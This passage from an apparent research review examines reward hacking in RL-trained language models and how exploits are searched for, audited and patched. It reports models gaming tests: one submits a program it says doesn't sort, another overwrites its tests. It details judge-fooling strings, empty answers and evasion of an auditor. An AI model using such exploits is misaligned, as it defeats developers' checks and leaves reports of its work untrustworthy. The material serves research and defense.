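Similar evidence comes from reinforcement learning. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) used GRPO to train models on programming problems with incomplete tests, without telling them about the flaws. In one example, the model solves a sorting problem legitimately at step 20. At step 40 it returns an object that counts as equal to anything, and its reasoning describes this as a proper way to match the expected output. By step 80 its reasoning includes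 doubt about whether the trick counts as a solution. At step 140 its reasoning includes both an acknowledgment that the program doesn't sort anything and a prediction that the tests will accept it, and the model submits the program.

An audit that asks a model to cheat therefore looks for a kind of reasoning that may appear only after the policy has begun to exploit the scorer. The audit can still find the right exploit, because whether an answer passes the tests doesn't depend on the reasoning behind it. But it is likely to misjudge how often the policy will find that exploit by accident. To catch the accidental cases, an auditor has to sample the policy on ordinary prompts and check the accepted answers independently.

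Asking a model about exploits can still give a useful warning once training is under way. Beigi and colleagues showed models a finished program and asked whether it was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and why. Before the models began exploiting the tests frequently, they became better at explaining how a wrong program could pass. Their scores on these questions also helped predict later exploitation while they were still exploiting the tests rarely. This is consistent with EleutherAI's finding, since a few accidental exploits can earn rewards long before exploitation becomes frequent.

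Harmless habits can also keep an exploit from disappearing. *Steering RL Training* describes the environment in which Qwen3-4B learned to overwrite its tests. In some runs, the researchers removed every cheating answer from the updates. The model still defined its own test function more and more often in answers that did not cheat, and the exploitation rate rose gradually to 0.9%.

Exploits of this kind are hard to detect from a policy's reasoning. Wang and colleagues had a language model read samples of reasoning and answers from their six exploited runs, one training step at a time. It flagged none of the three HealthBench runs, perhaps because a policy can add "feel free to ask" without reasoning about the judge. A second system, which compared answers from early and late in training, detected the exploit in all six runs.

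## Patching what search found and training again

Developers who find exploits before training usually repair the scorer, and they can then test how well the search predicted what a policy would learn. They fix only the exploits that search found, train one policy against the original scorer and another against the repaired one, and compare the two. If the first policy exploits its scorer and the second does not, search may have found the exploits that mattered. If the second policy learns a different exploit, search missed it.

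This test can mislead because a repair can do more than the developer intended. Lyu and colleagues masked single tricks with rules that changed nothing else about their judges, but fine-tuning a judge can change its verdict on any input. A judge that learns to reject hundreds of meaningless strings may become stricter about every submission without an answer, including kinds that search never tried. Exploitation could then stop even if search had found none of the exploits the policy would have learned. To rule this out, researchers would need a third judge, fine-tuned for just as long on ordinary wrong answers.

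### Searching among likely words

Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, ran the test on judges that answer yes or no. They searched for strings a language model might plausibly write, using *beam search*, which extends texts one token at a time and keeps only the most probable ones. Starting from a math question and a cue for the solution, they kept the 300 most likely first tokens, then the 200 most likely two-token strings, and so on down to five seven-token strings. They submitted each candidate to the judge as an answer and kept those it wrongly accepted. This took 30 to 40 minutes for 50 questions on one A100 processor.

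Li and colleagues compared the strings by *perplexity*, which is e raised to the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 10 means each token was about as unlikely as a one-in-ten pick. The most natural string beam search found for each question had a perplexity between 1 and 100, compared with 1 million to 100 million for strings from a gradient-based attack. They conclude that a policy could plausibly write the strings beam search found.

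That is far more realistic than a gradient-based attack, but a string with low perplexity can still be rare. A seven-token string with a perplexity of 10 has a probability of 1 in 10 million right after the cue, where a policy would normally begin a solution. Lyu and colleagues had tried using the same per-token average to predict which tricks a policy would exploit, and it did little better than chance.

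The strings included fragments of formatting, openings of solutions, and the markers that chat software uses to separate speakers. Li and colleagues ran two tests on them. In the replacement test, the string was the whole answer. For 22 of 24 combinations of six general-purpose judges and four data sets, more than 90% of the problems had at least one string that worked. These rates are high partly because the pools of strings were large. Against Llama 3.3 70B on MATH, the best single string worked on 33% of problems, but 99.9% of problems had at least one working string among the 936.

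In the append-only test, where the string followed an ordinary wrong answer, the average rate was 27.5% for Llama 3.2 3B, 23% for Qwen3-30B-A3B, and between 3.5% and 8% for three smaller Qwen and Gemma judges. The rate probably dropped because a wrong number gives the judge something to compare with the reference answer. The replacement rate therefore matters mainly for a policy that has stopped giving answers, while the append-only rate matters for one that still tries to solve the problem.

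### What the policies wrote

Li and colleagues then repaired Qwen3-30B-A3B by fine-tuning it on 10,000 examples. Half were correct answers. The other half was split equally among strings found by search, strings of this kind placed in plausible solution sentences, and ordinary wrong answers. The strings came only from searches on Qwen models, but the repair still worked against strings from Llama and Gemma models. The share of problems on which at least one of those strings succeeded fell from 98.3% to 0.4%.

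They trained a half-billion-parameter policy with GRPO, using ten runs per judge on each of MATH and GSM8K. Each run produced 8,000 answers, and they counted it as collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong ones. Five MATH runs and three GSM8K runs collapsed with the original judge, and none collapsed with the repaired one. If the repair had made no difference, all three GSM8K collapses would still have fallen among the original judge's runs about one time in ten. The drop in wrongly accepted answers is stronger evidence. The median fell from 168 to 40 on MATH and from 86 to 17 on GSM8K.

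Li and colleagues also inspected the 13,190 wrong answers that the original judge had accepted during training. Of these, 88% were empty, although they describe the policies as converging on the exploits that search had found. The beam search started with one-token strings, so it could not have returned an empty answer. It found some strings made only of spaces or line breaks, which an auditor might reasonably have treated as the same flaw. About 2% of the accepted wrong answers resembled the chat formatting that search had found.

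The repair still eliminated almost all of the exploitation. Accepted empty answers fell from 11,594 to 74, although the repair data had not targeted them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the defense generalized beyond the strings they had found. Most of the improvement came from closing a flaw outside the search, which is an example of the confound. The researchers did not train a policy against a judge fine-tuned only on ordinary wrong answers, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the found strings contributed.

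Some of the empty answers may also have come from unstable training. In three of the 20 runs with the repaired judge, the policy's answers shrank to an average of fewer than 30 words by the end, and in one of these runs they were empty, even though the judge rarely rewarded wrong answers. A policy that broke down this way would have received many more rewards from the original judge.

Two specialized judges show more clearly that the search could point in the wrong direction:

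| Judge | MATH problems on which at least one string worked | Result of training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, original | 100% | 8 of 20 runs collapsed |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, repaired | 13%, with strings from a new search | None of 20 runs collapsed |
| general-verifier | 0% | All 5 runs collapsed |
| Omni-Judge | 99.4% | No collapse |

The strings worked against general-verifier on fewer than 4% of problems in every data set, yet about half of the policy's answers in training were wrong answers that general-verifier accepted. When a solution broke off or contained no answer, the judge generated an answer in its own reasoning and then accepted the solution. Short strings hardly resemble an unfinished solution, which may be why they did not trigger this mistake. Sampling the policy and checking what the judge accepted would probably have revealed the mistake, since a small model often leaves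 solutions unfinished. Huang and colleagues' larger policy had not exploited the same judge in three runs.

Omni-Judge was vulnerable to chat-formatting strings that the small policy never wrote. Li and colleagues had taken these strings from searches on other models. When they searched with Omni-Judge itself, most of the accepted candidates contained the right answer. Only 35 were real exploits, and each worked on a single problem. Li and colleagues argue that strings from other models are better for finding what a policy might write, but here the search on Omni-Judge agreed better with the training result.

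### Using disagreement to find bad answers

Bukharin and colleagues also used their attacker's answers to repair reward models, which required knowing which answers were bad. Outside their experiment with a gold model, they had no reliable measure of quality, so they relied on the attacker's second reward model. They treated an answer as bad if the target rated it above average and the two models disagreed about it far more than about ordinary answers.

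They checked this assumption with the gold model. Disagreement had almost no correlation with quality among ordinary answers (−0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 among the attacker's answers, where disagreement was much larger. So only extreme disagreement is a useful sign of a bad answer. The method also misses any answer that both reward models overrate.

Human annotators largely confirmed the results on three leading reward models, judging the attacker's answer worse than an ordinary one in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases. One model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, another did not penalize gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the third gave higher scores to answers without punctuation.

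To repair the reward model, Bukharin and colleagues paired each attack with a better ordinary answer, added about 1,000 such pairs to the preference data, and trained a new reward model from scratch. They then attacked the new model and repeated the process. After two rounds the attack no longer worked. Policies trained against the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against an ordinary one. This improvement would have been hard to predict from accuracy, since the RewardBench score rose only from 83.3 to 84.0. The procedure took 672 hours on A100 processors, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

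The longer stability is poor evidence that the attacker found what ordinary policies exploit. In the experiment with the gold model, an over-trained policy rarely gave answers bad enough to count as successful attacks, and many of its answers were good apart from small faults, such as too much formatting. Patching the reward model against extreme examples therefore seems to have made it more resistant to much milder exploitation.

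Bukharin and colleagues included something close to the missing control, an existing method called RRM that expands the preference data with answers from other prompts, without searching for exploits. RRM also made training more stable, but less so than the attacker's examples did. The difference suggests that searching has a benefit beyond adding training data. But the two methods used different amounts of data, and the comparison doesn't show whether the benefit came from fixing the particular flaws that the attacker found.

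### An attacker and an auditor trained together

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained an attacker against a reward model while a second network, the auditor, learned to recognize its exploits. The auditor reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability that a high score is deserved. The attacker's reward is

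reward model's score + 0.5 × log(auditor's probability)

minus a KL penalty. If the auditor gives a probability of 0.9, the attacker loses only 0.05 points, but at a probability of 0.01 it loses 2.3. It therefore has to find exploits that the auditor cannot yet recognize.

The group labeled exploits without human help by looking for the attacker's answers that scored higher than the answer people had preferred. They gave most weight to those whose activations differed from the rejected answer's in a different direction than the preferred answer's did. When they later trained an ordinary policy, they multiplied each reward by the auditor's probability raised to the power of 2 or 3, so an answer with a probability of 0.2 kept at most 4% of its reward.

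For comparison, the group also retrained the reward model on the attacker's outputs and trained a policy without the auditor. This is a patch-and-retrain test. For Llama 3.1 8B, the results were:

| Behavior | Before reinforcement learning | Original reward model | Retrained reward model | With the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives in when a user disputes a correct answer | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
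| Average answer length, in tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Cheats on programming tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |

Retraining the reward model prevented 73% of the increase in giving in to users and 79% of the increase in length, but only 46% of the increase in cheating on tests. Beigi and colleagues attribute the remainder to policies finding ways around a repair that doesn't change. They can't confirm this from their measurements, because they counted three broad behaviors rather than individual exploits. The remaining cheating could be new tricks or old ones that retraining failed to fix.

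They also tested how well each auditor worked on exploits it had not seen. Without an auditor, answers in this experiment averaged 347 tokens. An auditor trained only on giving in to users cut this to 178, close to the 162 reached by one trained on length itself. The same auditor reduced cheating on tests only from 61.3% to 48.2%, while one trained on such cheating reduced it to 19.6%. These results give a rough idea of the size of the confound, since a defense can suppress exploits absent from its training data, but how well it does so depends on how similar they are to the exploits it was trained on.

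Attacks also transferred from one task to the other. An attacker trained only on programming gave in to users 58.7% of the time, up from 36.2% for the starting model. One trained only on giving in to users cheated on 28.3% of programming tasks, up from 4.2%. So when an auditor finds one kind of exploit, training on it may also change the policy's other behavior.

### When exploitation continues after a repair

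Developers can also search for exploits while the policy is learning them. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) had a language model read 32 of the policy's answers every five training steps and look for habits that the reward model seemed to favor. The language model could add one penalty at a time, and another model then checked every answer for the penalized habits.

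This procedure produced 20 penalties over 200 steps of training a policy to act as a counselor. Rarer habits disappeared within a few steps, while the most common ones persisted at low rates. The final policy scored 3.80 on an independent counseling benchmark, compared with 3.37 for a policy trained on the reward model alone.

More than 90% of the replies from the policy trained without penalties showed at least one of the 20 habits, and the average reply showed more than four. Some of the habits were present at the start, but the number per reply almost tripled during training. The exploits the group found by watching one run were therefore a good guide to what another policy learned against the same reward model.

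Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model on the habits they had found and then trained a policy against it, but this did not prevent reward hacking. So even a correct list of what policies exploit in one reward model is not enough to make the next one safe.

Sometimes a patch fails because it covers only the wording of an exploit. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes training a model in environments based on historical cases, including pharmaceutical patents and credit cards, and adding patches as the model found loopholes. Over 100 rounds, the model kept finding more. Later outputs often used the same underlying exploit but appeared to comply more closely with the patch's wording. A researcher who classified exploits by their wording would wrongly conclude that search had missed these, when it had found them and the patch had failed.

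### When the searcher also learns by reinforcement learning

An attacker trained by reinforcement learning has the same limits on exploration as an ordinary policy, so if it finds an exploit, at least some language model can reach that exploit through training.

The attacker has a different objective, however. Suppose one reward model scores an exploit 1.0 and an honest answer 0.8, so an ordinary policy gains 0.2 by switching to the exploit. Suppose also that a second reward model scores the exploit −1.0 and the honest answer 0.8, and that the attacker's reward is the first score minus the second. The attacker then gets a reward of 2.0 for the exploit and 0 for the honest answer, so it gains ten times as much as the ordinary policy by switching. Under the two-option growth law, the attacker could learn an exploit ten times as rare in the same number of steps. Bukharin and colleagues gave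 the second model even more weight.

Beigi and colleagues made the attacker's objective more realistic by giving it the same auditor-weighted reward as the later policy. The attacker's yield of verified exploits fell from 0.71 to 0.44, because good answers now earned high rewards too. The higher yield is better for repair, but the lower one may be more informative for forecasting what the policy will learn.

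Constraints can also make an attacker miss exploits. Beigi and colleagues trained their attacker with a KL penalty weight of 0.1, twice the weight they used for the later policy. In the two-option model, an exploit with a reward advantage of 1 can grow to at most about 22,000 times its starting odds with a weight of 0.1, and about 485 million times with a weight of 0.05. An exploit that started at 1 in 10 million could then never exceed about 0.2% of the attacker's answers, but it could come to dominate the policy's answers if training sampled it often enough.

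Both groups started the attacker from the same model as the policy they later trained. A developer who reuses an old attacker's results for a new model loses that advantage, because the new model may rarely write those exploits and may often write others the attacker never tried.
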